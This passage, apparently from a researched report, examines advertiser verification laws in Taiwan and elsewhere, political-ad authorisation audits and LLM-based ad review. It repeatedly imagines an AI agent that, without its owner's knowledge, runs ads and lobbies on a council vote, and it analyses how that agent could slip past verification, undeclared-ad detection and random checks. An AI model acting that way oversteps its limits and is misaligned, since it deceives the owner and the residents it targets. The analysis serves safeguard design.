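In July 2024, Taiwan passed a broader law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. It covers Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging service LINE, and its verification duties took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. Platforms must verify both the advertiser and whoever pays for the ad, and must usually name both on the ad. If the police or a ministry reports a suspected scam ad, the platform has to remove or block it within 24 hours, temporarily suspend the advertiser's account and hand over the identity information it holds. A platform that fails to do so may have to help compensate the victims.

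Taiwan's law lets platforms match the strength of the check to the risk. Acceptable methods range from a digital signature or a comparison of bank details to a one-time password. A password sent to a phone only shows that somebody controls the phone, so an advertiser may count as verified without anyone checking an identity document. According to Jon Loomer's *Beneficiary and Payer in Taiwan*, the requirement applies to any ad that can reach people in Taiwan, including ads in worldwide campaigns.

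Meta's staff wrote that regulators in Taiwan had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. At that rate, fines for 1,900 ads would have equaled the $342 million Meta earned in a year from all the rule-breaking ads it showed there. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan and that leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

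Taiwan has fined Meta far less than the company's staff feared. In 2025, it fined Meta a total of about $590,000 for four violations. On one day in August 2026, it added two fines totalling about $330,000, one for an AI-generated likeness that Meta hadn't labelled and the other for Meta's handling of scam ads, according to UDN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*.

Singapore requires verification under its Online Criminal Harms Act. Advertisers had until the end of June 2025 to verify who benefits from their ads and who pays for them, according to Swipe Insight's *Meta Ads Updates Verification Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Singapore*. In February 2024, Singapore's police had reported that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims were scammed through Facebook or Instagram. The government has since told Reuters that it will broaden its verification rules, so it evidently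 doesn't consider the problem solved.

### How far scam ads fell

By Meta's own calculation, about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or banned products before verification became compulsory for everyone. One internal analysis found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted verification details. If that compares totals, those who had submitted details still produced a third of the problematic advertising. The gap may also exaggerate the effect of verification, because dishonest advertisers had more reason to avoid it while it was optional.

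Meta found in tests that compulsory verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam ads by 96% over the past year, and scam ads impersonating someone by 94%.

The ministry's newer figures show even larger falls. Its scans of advertising platforms for high-risk scams found 77,484 investment ads in the worst week of 2024, compared with an average of 388 a week in June 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026). Impersonation ads fell from a peak of 38,139 a week to about 670. Comparing a peak with an average overstates the falls, but not by much. If a typical week in 2024 had half as many scam ads as the worst one, the falls would still be about 99% for investment ads and 96% for impersonation ads.

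The difference from Meta's figure has more to do with Taiwan's other measures. Taiwan introduced verification alongside the 24-hour removal rule, a public website for reporting scams and an AI system that scans ads. By July 2026 the website had received 1.1 million reports, about half of which officials confirmed as fraudulent. In June 2025 the ministry credited AI with reducing fake celebrity ads from more than 30,000 a week to fewer than 1,000 (Taipei Times, 2025). The ministry's percentages therefore measure the effect of the whole campaign against fraud.

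Meta's 29% figure comes closer to isolating the effect of verification, but it is the largest fall the company measured and covers only the immediate effect. The effect could grow over time if banned advertisers struggle to return under the same name, or shrink if fraudsters learn to pass verification.

The two sides also counted different ads. The ministry's figures cover two kinds of scam that its scans can recognise. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the government shares the patterns it finds with the platforms, which use them to train their detection systems. Ads that resemble the ministry's examples are therefore the most likely to disappear, so the ministry's count could fall faster than fraud in general. In Japan, Meta similarly removed scam ads by repeating the searches that regulators were running in its ad library.

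Meta's removals suggest that many fraudsters are still trying to run ads. Meta removed more than 3.1 million scam ads in Taiwan between January and mid-July 2026, according to UDN's *Meta 公布2026上半年在台打詐成果 主動移除台灣逾310萬則詐騙廣告* (2026). That is about 110,000 a week, while the ministry's scans were finding roughly 1,000. Meta may have blocked many of these ads before anyone saw them, and others would fall outside the ministry's two categories.

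Meta's definition of a scam has gaps too. When Singapore's police gave the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, its staff found that only 23% broke its policies as written. The rest included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies. A count based on Meta's policies would miss most of the police's examples.

The number of victims is arguably a better measure than either count of ads. Police in Taiwan received 43% fewer telecom and online fraud cases in July 2026 than in August 2024, and losses were 71% lower. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the fall in the ministry's ad counts. The police figures also include frauds that involve no ads, and work by the police, banks and phone companies may explain some of the improvement.

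Meta's platforms still accounted for 84% of the platform fraud cases that Taiwan's police recorded in the first four months of 2026, according to *今年詐騙財損已達13億 數發部：Meta已加入打詐「好人隊」* (鍾, 2026). Some of these cases began with ordinary posts and messages, which don't require advertiser verification. From June 2026, Meta suspended more than 7,900 users of Threads, its text-based social network, over offers of free gifts and suspiciously cheap goods. Fraudsters who can no longer buy ads may be turning to free posts, but nobody seems to have measured how many have.

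### Where the blocked ads went

Many fraudsters advertise in several countries at once and let Meta's algorithm divide the budget among them. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, it showed that advertiser's ads more often in the other countries they had targeted.

Suppose a scammer splits $1,000 of advertising equally between Taiwan and four other countries. Once the scammer can no longer advertise in Taiwan, each of the other four gets $250 instead of $200. Taiwan's figures improve, but the scammer spends and Meta earns as much as before. Meta's staff observed this in their experiments. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and the harm would move with it.

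The 29% fall is therefore a local figure, and the worldwide reduction must have been smaller. Meta's staff concluded that unless the company enforced verification everywhere, it would mostly be moving scams to other countries. They also warned that those countries were likely to introduce their own rules.

An ordinary fraudster loses little by moving ads to a country without compulsory verification, because a victim in Brazil can be worth as much as one in Taiwan. Moving would not help the agent that wants to question nurses at one hospital. If verification were compulsory in that hospital's country, the agent would have to pass the check, find an account that had already passed, or reach the nurses without ads.

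### What verification would cost Meta

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion. It could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue (about $7.9 billion a year at the 2024 level) by blocking advertisers who remained unverified. Some of that revenue would come from scams, but some would come from honest businesses that never sent their documents.

Meta also asked a firm that verifies advertisers for Google what it would charge. The firm quoted at least $20 per advertiser, which one document described as too expensive. Meta's spokesperson said the company turned the firm down because its process took too long. At $20 each, $2 billion would pay for checks on 100 million advertisers, so the $2 billion estimate presumably includes much more than a vendor's fee.

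For a platform, $20 is a significant cost on a small customer, nearly 7% of the $300 that the garden centre's agent planned to spend. But the advertiser wouldn't necessarily pay it, so the check could be expensive for Meta without raising the buyer's cost of running a bad campaign.

The documents indicate that Meta could introduce universal advertiser verification in any country in less than six weeks. It chose to do so only where lawmakers required it. In Hong Kong, a Meta lobbyist claimed to have persuaded regulators to drop language that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. Policy staff planned to announce a voluntary worldwide programme in 2025, but the company's leaders cancelled it. Meta later set a target for verified advertisers to account for 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026.

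Meta argues publicly that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside tools with a higher impact. The results from Taiwan partly support this. Verification alone seems to have removed up to 29% of scam ads at first, and the large falls came from a combination of measures. But this is a weak argument against verifying everyone, since an immediate reduction of that size would be substantial on a platform that shows billions of scam ads a day. Meta's own staff wrote in November 2024 that know-your-customer policies were "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks".

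### The law elsewhere

Outside Taiwan and Singapore, the requirements now in force are mostly narrower. Meta's rule for securities and investment ads in India, which Barua described, took effect no earlier than July 28, 2025, and Meta displays the verified details on the ad. According to Google's *Financial Services Verification*, Google's financial verification applies in countries including India, the UK and Australia, and advertisers must complete it separately for each country. The requirement also covers businesses outside finance if they target people who appear to be looking for certain financial services, which makes it harder to avoid by claiming to sell something else.

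The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, but leaves them considerable choice about how. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had breached this duty by failing to protect users from scam ads. The Commission's investigation found millions of deceptive ads with billions of views in the EU, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. Meta had identified scam ads as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, and the risk had stayed largely the same.

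According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*, the Commission said Meta hadn't introduced or adapted measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically. A system built to detect such accounts would probably look for volume and repetition, so it might catch an AI agent that opened a hundred accounts but would be less likely to notice one that opened a single account and ran one small campaign.

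The Commission wants Meta to verify who is behind its ads, among other changes, but it can't yet fine the company or compel it to do so on the basis of these findings. Meta can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides, and it has already rejected the findings. Its spokesperson said the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms its view, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. That would be more than $12 billion at the 2025 level, about six times what Meta expected universal verification to cost.

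In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on payment services legislation that would require financial advertisers to show the largest platforms that they are authorised to offer their services.

American regulators are at an earlier stage. On September 24, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on whether platforms should have to do more about ads that impersonate businesses or government agencies. Its questions cover advertiser verification, the cost to honest advertisers, and whether platforms that follow the rules should have some protection from liability. According to National Law Review, the FTC has not proposed rule text or placed new duties on platforms. The SCAM Act, a bill in Congress, would require platforms to verify advertisers, but it remains a proposal.

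A rule limited to impersonation would miss some of the ads an agent might want to run. It could apply if the questionnaire was falsely presented as the hospital's, but not if the agent ran the ad under the garden centre's own name.

### Stopping a determined buyer

Horwitz could advertise in other countries instead, but a buyer who needs to reach people in a particular place has more reason to look for a way to get past verification.

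A more committed buyer can operate as a legally registered company. Police accuse a marketing firm in Tainan, founded in 2023 and legally registered, of making and placing Facebook ads for fraud rings. Its staff allegedly bought accounts and phone numbers in other people's names and ran ads that impersonated well-known investment experts. The police linked the firm's ad accounts to 36 victims who lost about $1.9 million, and they arrested 13 people, according to UDN's *影／數位行銷公司收詐團2800萬助在臉書海量投廣告 詐騙36人逾5500萬*. The woman accused of leading the scheme said she didn't know her clients' ads were scams.

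The digital ministry noticed unusual payments for the ads and alerted the police, who then obtained the ads and registration details from Meta, according to UDN's *台南行銷公司被控勾結詐團 臉書投放朱家泓假投資廣告騙千萬*. Meta says it also spotted the firm and passed on what it knew. The ads began in July 2023, and the police made their first search in August 2025. Some or all of the ads may have run before verification became compulsory, so the case doesn't prove that the firm got past the new rules. But a check of its company registration would have shown that it was a real company. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) had warned that scammers could also keep advertising through shell companies abroad, where Taiwan's police couldn't easily reach them.

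Meta's recent enforcement in Taiwan also suggests that verification alone doesn't keep determined fraudsters out. Meta added further checks for high-risk advertisers in the first half of 2026, and by mid-July it had disabled more than 40,000 ad accounts involved in scams that year. It may have caught some of these accounts before they completed verification. In September, the ministry was still telling platforms to strengthen identity checks on risky accounts and stop banned advertisers from returning through related accounts.

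The evidence that compulsory verification reduces the volume of bad ads is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it stops a particular buyer. A fraudster who runs thousands of disposable accounts is hampered if each one needs a new identity. An agent acting alone might need only one identity, which it could use for every campaign it managed to run before the platform noticed.

Even universal verification would not stop a delegated agent from misusing its operator's account, since the operator would already have completed it.

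## Authorisation for political ads

A platform's strictest identity check usually applies to political advertisers. Facebook introduced political-ad authorisation in 2018, after Russian buyers had used its ads to reach American voters around the 2016 election, and Google introduced a similar check the same year. The advertiser must prove its identity and location, name whoever is paying in a line on the ad, and accept that the ad will go into a public archive. Unlike ordinary advertiser verification, this check depends on what the ad is about, so a business that verified its account years ago may still need authorisation before it can run a political ad.

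### The rules in the United States

Meta's rules cover more ads than Google's. According to Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, an advertiser needs authorisation for any ad by or about a candidate, political figure or party, and any ad about an election, referendum, ballot initiative or "social issue". Some news publishers are exempt.

Meta requires an unexpired ID from the country where the ads will run. A guide for American candidates, *Getting Verified to Run Political Ads on Facebook*, describes the rest of the procedure. The advertiser uploads a photo of a government ID, records a short live selfie video and confirms the last four digits of a Social Security number. If this digital check doesn't work, Meta sends a postcard to confirm that the advertiser can receive mail at a local address. The postcard was once a standard step but now seems to be a fallback.

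The advertiser also needs a "Paid for by" line, which Meta verifies. Meta says American advertisers have to supply further details for it, such as a tax number or an ID from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance.

Google's check covers only election ads. Google's *Political content* defines these as ads that feature a federal, state or territory officeholder or candidate, a political party at one of those levels, or a state or territory ballot measure that has qualified for the ballot. Google adopted this definition in July 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Gains New Checkbox*. The definition leaves out mayors, town councils and any issue with no candidate or qualified ballot measure attached. Google lets other political content run under its ordinary ad rules unless a local restriction applies.

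Google's check may involve two steps, each taking up to five business days, according to Google's *Apply for Election Ads verification*. If an agency places the ads, Google must verify the client, not the agency. An organisation can prove its tax number with a letter from the tax authority, a recent bank statement or a business credit report, according to Google's *Update to Political content policy (January 2022)* (2022).

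Both companies also have rules about AI-made content in these ads. Meta requires advertisers to disclose realistic images, video or audio made or edited with another company's generative AI tools if they show a real person doing something they didn't do, a person who doesn't exist, or an event that didn't happen. On June 1, 2026, five months before the midterm elections, Meta also began detecting AI-made media automatically and adding an "AI Info" label, which users can reach through a menu on the ad. Google's advertisers disclose AI-made content by ticking a box in their campaign settings, and Google adds a label itself in some formats.

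These rules don't cover written text. They also don't require an advertiser to reveal that software chose the audience or bought the ad. An agent could therefore write a political ad and illustrate it with a real photograph without having to disclose anything under these rules.

Some platforms refuse political ads altogether. *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (Papakyriakopoulos, Tessono and colleagues, 2022) reports that TikTok banned them at the time but still hosted many political videos, including some from influencers with direct links to political organisations. Google refuses ads featuring candidates or parties in South Korea and Taiwan. In Washington state, Google and Meta refuse ads about state and local candidates and ballot measures.

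### Who decides that an ad is political

Authorisation starts when the advertiser declares an ad political or the platform detects that it is. If Meta's review catches an undeclared political ad, the ad never runs. If Meta detects it only after it goes live, Meta takes the ad down and adds it to the ad library without a payer's name, because the advertiser never supplied one.

A dishonest advertiser therefore has good reason not to declare that an ad is political. If Meta doesn't notice, the advertiser doesn't have to show extra ID or name who paid. In most countries, the ad also disappears from the ad library when it stops running. On Google, an advertiser who declares an election ad also loses most targeting options.

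Social issue ads are hard to notice because their definition depends partly on the ad's purpose. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) explains that Facebook defines social issues as sensitive topics that are heavily debated, may affect an election or relate to legislation. An ad on such a topic needs authorisation only if it seeks to influence public opinion. A hospital's ad for a vaccination clinic and a campaigner's ad about vaccines could use many of the same words, even though their purposes differ.

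People also struggle to apply this definition. Three of the researchers applied it to 300 American ads that Facebook had flagged as political and couldn't agree on 23% of them.

### What the early audits found

Facebook's first version of the check was quick to pass. Edelson, Dey and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency*, signed up as political advertisers. They uploaded an American ID, and about five minutes later Facebook approved it and let them post political ads. Facebook also mailed them a postcard to confirm their address. It would suspend advertisers who hadn't replied within 30 days, but their ads could run until then, which is plenty of time for a campaign before a local vote.

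Facebook didn't check the sponsor line. A Vice News reporter exploited this to post ads that appeared to come from US senators. Facebook acknowledged the problem but claimed that the line couldn't be vetted effectively at its scale. Google was already checking an FEC or tax number for every political advertiser in its archive.

Facebook tightened its rules a year later. Harbath and Schiff (2019) wrote in *Updates to Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics in the US* that advertisers "shouldn't be able to cover up who is paying for ads". The marketing firm IMPACT reported that advertisers would need an American street address, a phone number, and a business email address that matched their website. They would also have to choose one of five further ways to identify themselves, three of which showed that they were registered with the government. These rules would have made the reporter's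 trick considerably harder, provided the advertiser declared the ad as political.

*Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, 2021) tested whether platforms mistook non-political ads for political ones and blocked them. In September and October 2018, seven testers posted 477 ads that had nothing to do with the midterm elections but might look as if they did. Some were for albums by musicians who shared a surname with a candidate, and others invited people to national parks or Veterans Day parades.

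Facebook wrongly blocked 10 of 238 ads (4.2%), and nine of the ten were for parks or parades. Google blocked none of its 239, but this doesn't prove it was more accurate, since a system that never blocked anything would have had the same score. The researchers didn't post real campaign ads to see which ones the platforms would miss, partly because US tax law bars universities like theirs from campaigning.

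*Facebook Ads Monitor* (Silva, Vaz de Melo and colleagues, 2020) looked for political ads that lacked Facebook's official election label during Brazil's 2018 election. 715 volunteers actively used a browser extension that copied the ads they saw on Facebook, except those with the label. A classifier, set to a high threshold to limit false alarms, marked 835 of 38,110 collected ads (about 2%) as political.

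The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and found that 19 weren't political, including one from an ice-cream shop that presented its products as candidates. They were unsure about two more. Because the threshold was high, the classifier probably missed some political ads, so 2% is likely an underestimate for this sample.

Not all the advertisers were hiding, since 90 of the ads they hadn't declared to Facebook included the electoral wording or tax number that Brazilian law required. Some of these advertisers may have misunderstood the process. But only parties and politicians could legally buy political ads during the campaign, and 28 of the 232 advertisers behind the clearly political ads in the hand-checked sample were not parties, politicians or news organisations.

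### The largest audit

Le Pochat and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, collecting 33.8 million ads between July 2020 and February 2021 from 215,030 Facebook pages that had each run at least one ad Facebook knew to be political. They rechecked each ad two weeks after it first appeared to see whether Facebook had taken action.

To count missed ads without judging each one, the researchers selected pages that clearly belonged to politicians, parties and other political organisations. Facebook requires such pages to declare every ad. It caught 6,010 of the 122,973 ads they had not declared, or 4.9%. In the United States, it caught 416 of 11,356, or 3.7%.

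These percentages leave out ads that Facebook stopped before they ran, so they don't measure an undeclared ad's total risk of being caught. Facebook said that before the 2020 election it rejected about 3.3 million ad submissions aimed at the US because the advertiser hadn't completed authorisation, though some may have been repeated attempts to run the same ad. Facebook's first review evidently stopped many submissions, but an undeclared ad that got past it was unlikely to be caught later.

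Most political advertisers complied. The missed American ads made up less than 1% of all ads from the clearly political American pages. Authorisation therefore made a large amount of political advertising traceable, mostly because advertisers cooperated.

Facebook also flagged many ads that weren't political. Of the 300 flagged American ads that the researchers examined, 55% were outside the policy, 22% were clearly within it, and the rest were in dispute. Facebook took down a Las Vegas Ford dealership's ad inviting people to look at its new cars and prices, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook*. Making the system more sensitive would have caught more undeclared political ads, but it would also have removed more ads that weren't political.

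When Facebook caught an ad that was still running, it was usually fast. Half of the ads it flagged within two weeks had run for less than two days. But half of political ads run for less than three days. Le Pochat and colleagues found another 49,263 ads that Facebook had probably flagged only after they finished. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues, who studied ads from the same election, found cases in which a platform acted only after millions of views, or flagged one ad but not another with the same content.

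Pages faced few lasting consequences for having ads flagged. The 75 pages with the most flagged ads all kept advertising. Of the 13,900 pages with at least one flagged ad, 3.3% later disappeared from Facebook, compared with 7.2% of all pages in the study.

The researchers could only follow pages already known to have run at least one political ad, which would exclude most ordinary businesses, such as garden centres. They also counted missed ads only from obviously political pages, where Facebook could have relied on the advertiser's identity. A platform has less evidence that an ad is political when it comes from an ordinary business. Le Pochat and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sosnovik and Goga, which found that advertisers had left 4% of strongly political ads and 26% of marginal ones undeclared.

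All these figures are at least five years old. Language models have improved a lot since then, so Meta can probably recognise political ads better now. But we can't tell from the audits how many undeclared ads ran during the 2026 midterms. And even with better software, Meta can't fully settle what counts as political when careful human readers disagree.

### The European ban

In the European Union, bans by Meta and Google have largely replaced authorisation. A regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising applied from October 2025. That month, Meta stopped accepting ads about politics, elections and social issues in the EU, blaming "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Google also prohibits ads in the EU that meet the regulation's definition of political advertising. Both companies make exceptions for some official information, such as how and when to vote.

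The regulation's definition covers ads by or for political actors, except purely private or commercial ones. It also covers any ad that is designed and likely to influence an election, voting behaviour, or a legislative or regulatory process, including at the local level.

A ban on political ads stops advertisers who would have declared their ads and shown an ID. Those who would not have declared them face much the same risk of detection as before, because the platform still has to recognise their ads as political. A ban therefore depends on the platform's classifier even more than authorisation does.

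Facebook's temporary ban on American political ads after the November 2020 election offers some evidence of what to expect. Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 pages that had declared all their ads before the election and then ran 71,426 undeclared ones after it. The researchers considered these ads very likely to be political. Five of the most frequently flagged pages had declared their ads until the election and then stopped doing so, and Facebook caught only 3% of the ads they ran afterwards.

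Enforcement may also vary across the EU's many languages. In Argentina, Malaysia and North Macedonia, between 30% and 45% of the ads from political pages were neither declared nor caught, compared with 0.85% in the US. Part of that gap may be due to advertisers being less used to declaring their ads, rather than to how well the software handled each language.

### An agent takes sides in a planning dispute

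Suppose a developer wants to build a data centre on farmland near the garden centre, and the town council will vote on the rezoning in ten days. Without asking the owner, the garden centre's agent decides to spend $300 on ads that say the project will bring jobs and urge residents to tell the council they support it.

On Google, these ads would probably not trigger the election check at any point, because they feature no state or federal politician, party or ballot measure. Naming the mayor wouldn't change that, but a picture of the governor at the site would. If the town held a local vote on the question, Google would refuse the ads in a few states, including Idaho and Nevada. In most other places it would still treat them as ordinary advertising, but not in Seattle, where it bars ads about any political matter of local importance.

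Meta's rules are more likely to apply, but not certain to. The dispute is heated, the ads try to change opinions, and Meta's list of social issues for the US includes the economy and the environment. The original 2018 list also included infrastructure separately, according to Axios' *Facebook rolls out issue ads policy* (2018). But an ad about new jobs at a building site could pass for ordinary business promotion. A local referendum would remove the doubt, since Meta's policy covers any referendum.

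If the agent declares that the ads are political, authorisation begins before they run. Unless the owner has already completed it, Meta will ask for the owner's ID and a live video of their face. The agent can't easily complete these checks without the owner finding out, so authorisation is a better safeguard against a delegated agent than ordinary verification.

If the agent doesn't declare its political ads, Meta's ad review could still trigger the authorisation requirement. Indiegraf's *How do I set up a Meta ads disclaimer?*, a help page for news publishers, warns that Meta often flags ads that touch on housing or government accountability. An ad about a council vote might well be flagged for the same reason. The agent would then have to change the ad, give up or involve the owner. Repeated rejections can lead Meta to restrict the account, which the owner would probably notice.

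Once the ads are live, Meta's systems could still flag them, or a resident who opposes the data centre could report them. The campaign's size wouldn't attract much attention, since Edelson and colleagues found that 82% of political ads on Facebook cost less than $100. If the agent spends its $300 over a weekend, even a two-day delay in removing the ads would let most of them reach their audience.

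The owner may already have completed authorisation, perhaps to support a school funding measure the year before. In that case the agent could declare the ads and run them under the garden centre's name. The "Paid for by" line would be correct, but residents would wrongly conclude that the owner wanted the data centre.

If an agent acting alone declares its ads as political, it would need an American to go through authorisation in its place, which is a serious obstacle. If it doesn't declare them, and nobody flags them, it faces only the checks that apply to any other new advertiser.

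In an EU country, Google's policy would prohibit the same ads as an attempt to influence a local regulatory process. The owner's documents couldn't change that, so no authorisation request would alert the owner to what the agent was doing.

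## Automated review of ads

Political-ad authorisation protects against a dishonest advertiser only if the platform's software recognises the ad as political. Platforms also rely mainly on software to find ads that break their other rules, such as those against scams and banned goods. The software has to do this within hours, without blocking too many honest businesses.

### From submission to a decision

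An advertiser has to finish the landing page before submitting an ad, because Google reviews the two together. Responsive Search Ads are text ads that Google assembles from an advertiser's headlines and descriptions. By the end of 2025, Google was instantly reviewing most new ones, and it planned to extend instant review to more formats in 2026, according to its *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*.

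Classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, do much of the inspection. One might estimate the probability that an ad's text promotes a scam, while others examine the picture or the landing page. Google also considers the account's age, its past violations and the pattern of its campaigns. Google (2025) lists user complaints, consumer reviews and regulators' warnings among its other sources.

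A platform can combine these signals into a risk score, then approve ads with low scores, reject those with high scores and send some of the rest to a human. According to Google's *How automation is used in content moderation*, the company's AI removes some ads by itself and flags others to trained staff when the decision depends on context. The staff's decisions then become training data for the AI.

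Even an obviously bad ad can pass. When Horwitz placed his get-rich-quick ads through rented accounts, Meta's systems offered to improve them with AI.

### Language models as reviewers

Older ad review systems relied heavily on keywords and on classifiers trained on thousands of labelled examples. Language models can instead apply a rule written in ordinary words. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets Google create an image classifier by describing the violation.

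Running a large model on every ad used to cost too much. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google reduced the number of images a language model had to review for sexual content. Google started with 400 million images from 30 days of ads and selected those that resembled known violations, came from accounts with a bad record or scored badly on an older classifier. Removing duplicates and taking a varied sample left about 400,000 images for the language model to judge. Google then applied each decision to near-identical images, which doubled the number of ads it labelled as violations.

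This method is good at catching copies of ads Google has already seen. It is less likely to catch a new kind of ad from an account with a clean record, because the ad may never reach the language model. Google's move to instant review suggests it can now examine far more ads individually.

Google has also tried judging the advertiser as a whole. *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (Wallace, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) notes that bad advertisers submit many similar ads in the hope that some will pass. Its system gave a language model a profile of the advertiser, including its ads, web domains and targeting, and asked whether the advertiser was breaking the policy on sexual content. On a small hand-checked sample, the model correctly cleared 95% of the innocent advertisers, and 97% of those it cleared were innocent. The main aim was to stop Google from wrongly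 flagging good advertisers, but the same profile could help find bad ones.

Some of the best evidence on error rates comes from Tencent, the Chinese technology company. *RAVEN* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day test of a model for reviewing video ads on a fifth of a live platform's traffic. About 82% of the violations the model reported were real (its precision), and it missed about one in five of the violations in the sample (a recall of about 80%). The older models had 71% precision and 67% recall.

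Comparing an ad with its landing page is harder. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which one model summarises the ad and the page, and a second model uses the summaries to decide whether the ad is misleading. In a test on about 2,000 expert-labelled ads, the system caught 93% of the misleading ads but also flagged 19% of the honest ones. A model that had only instructions and no special training flagged almost half of the honest ads.

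### Checks after an ad goes live

A platform can correct some of these mistakes later. Tencent's staff check a random sample of live ads to find violations the model missed and to discover new kinds of violations. They also decide appeals from advertisers who think the model was wrong. Tencent retrains the model on both sorts of error.

Random checks work much better against a large operation than a small one. Suppose a platform rechecks one live ad in every 1,000. A fraudster running 1,000 ads has a 63% chance that at least one will be checked, which may lead investigators to the rest. The garden centre's agent, with a single ad for nurses, has a 0.1% chance of being checked.

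User reports depend less on volume, since a single suspicious person can file one, but the platform still has to act on it. Google says AI helped it act on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers' private messages. The rate for ads may have been different.

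### When a ban is worthwhile

A platform that suspects an advertiser of fraud can make two mistakes. It can ban an honest advertiser, at a cost we can call C_wrong, or leave a fraudster active, at a cost of C_missed. Let p be the probability that the advertiser is a fraudster. The expected cost of a ban is (1 − p) × C_wrong, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_missed. A ban is worthwhile when

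p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_wrong

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If banning an honest advertiser is as bad as missing a fraudster, the platform should ban anyone who is more likely than not to be a fraudster. Horwitz reported that Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud. That threshold is right only if banning one honest advertiser is as bad as missing 19 fraudsters, because 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95. Meta acts as though this were true, though it may not have reached its threshold this way.

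If 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudsters, Meta's threshold lets all of them stay. This protects about ten honest businesses but leaves about 90 fraudsters active.

The result also depends on whose losses the platform counts. Meta loses a paying customer when it wrongly bans an advertiser, but victims bear most of the damage when it misses a fraudster. If Meta gave the victims' losses more weight, C_missed would rise and the threshold for a ban would fall. The threshold for rejecting a single ad can be lower than for a ban, because an honest advertiser can edit the ad or appeal without losing the account.

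When few accounts are bad, it is hard to be highly certain that a flagged account is bad. Consider a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 advertiser accounts, of which 2% are bad. Its detector catches 90% of the bad accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad accounts | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest accounts | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
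| All accounts | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

More than a third of the accounts the detector flags are honest, so a flagged account has only a 65% chance of being bad. To raise that to 95% while still catching 18,000 bad accounts, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 950 accounts, or roughly one in 1,000 honest ones.

The same arithmetic applies to the system that Ahmed and colleagues tested. Their published error rates imply that about 77% of the weighted test sample was misleading. If only 2% of a million ads were misleading and the error rates stayed the same, the system would flag about 190,000 honest ads and fewer than 19,000 misleading ones. Everyday ads may be easier to judge than those in the test, but a platform couldn't reject everything such a system flagged.

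AI agents misusing their operators' accounts are presumably much rarer than fraudsters. If 20 of the million accounts were misused this way, a detector with the error rates in the table would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 other accounts, so about one flag in 557 would be correct.

### What Meta did about likely fraudsters

For likely fraudsters below the threshold for a ban, Meta relied on penalty bids, which make it more expensive to win an auction. If the penalty doubled the price of an ad, a fraudster who used to take $1.50 from victims for every $1 of advertising would take only 75 cents and lose money, while one who used to take $3 would still take $1.50 and could carry on. Stone, Meta's spokesperson, said tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Meta also earned more from each scam ad that still ran, which made up for some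 of the lost sales.

Meta also raised prices for Beijing Tengze, the large advertiser with the false address, instead of dropping it. Meta says it later cut ties with the company.

An agent that isn't trying to make a profit would reach fewer people, but there is no price at which its campaign would start to lose money.

Meta was also lenient with advertisers it had already flagged. According to a 2024 document that Horwitz saw, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Some bigger spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could get more than 500 strikes and keep their accounts. An agent that runs one short campaign would probably finish long before Meta had flagged it eight times.

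According to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 was told not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million over the six months. This included revenue lost by blocking honest advertisers by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk." If the $135 million had been a firm limit, the team could have removed less than 4% of that revenue, even if it never blocked an honest advertiser.

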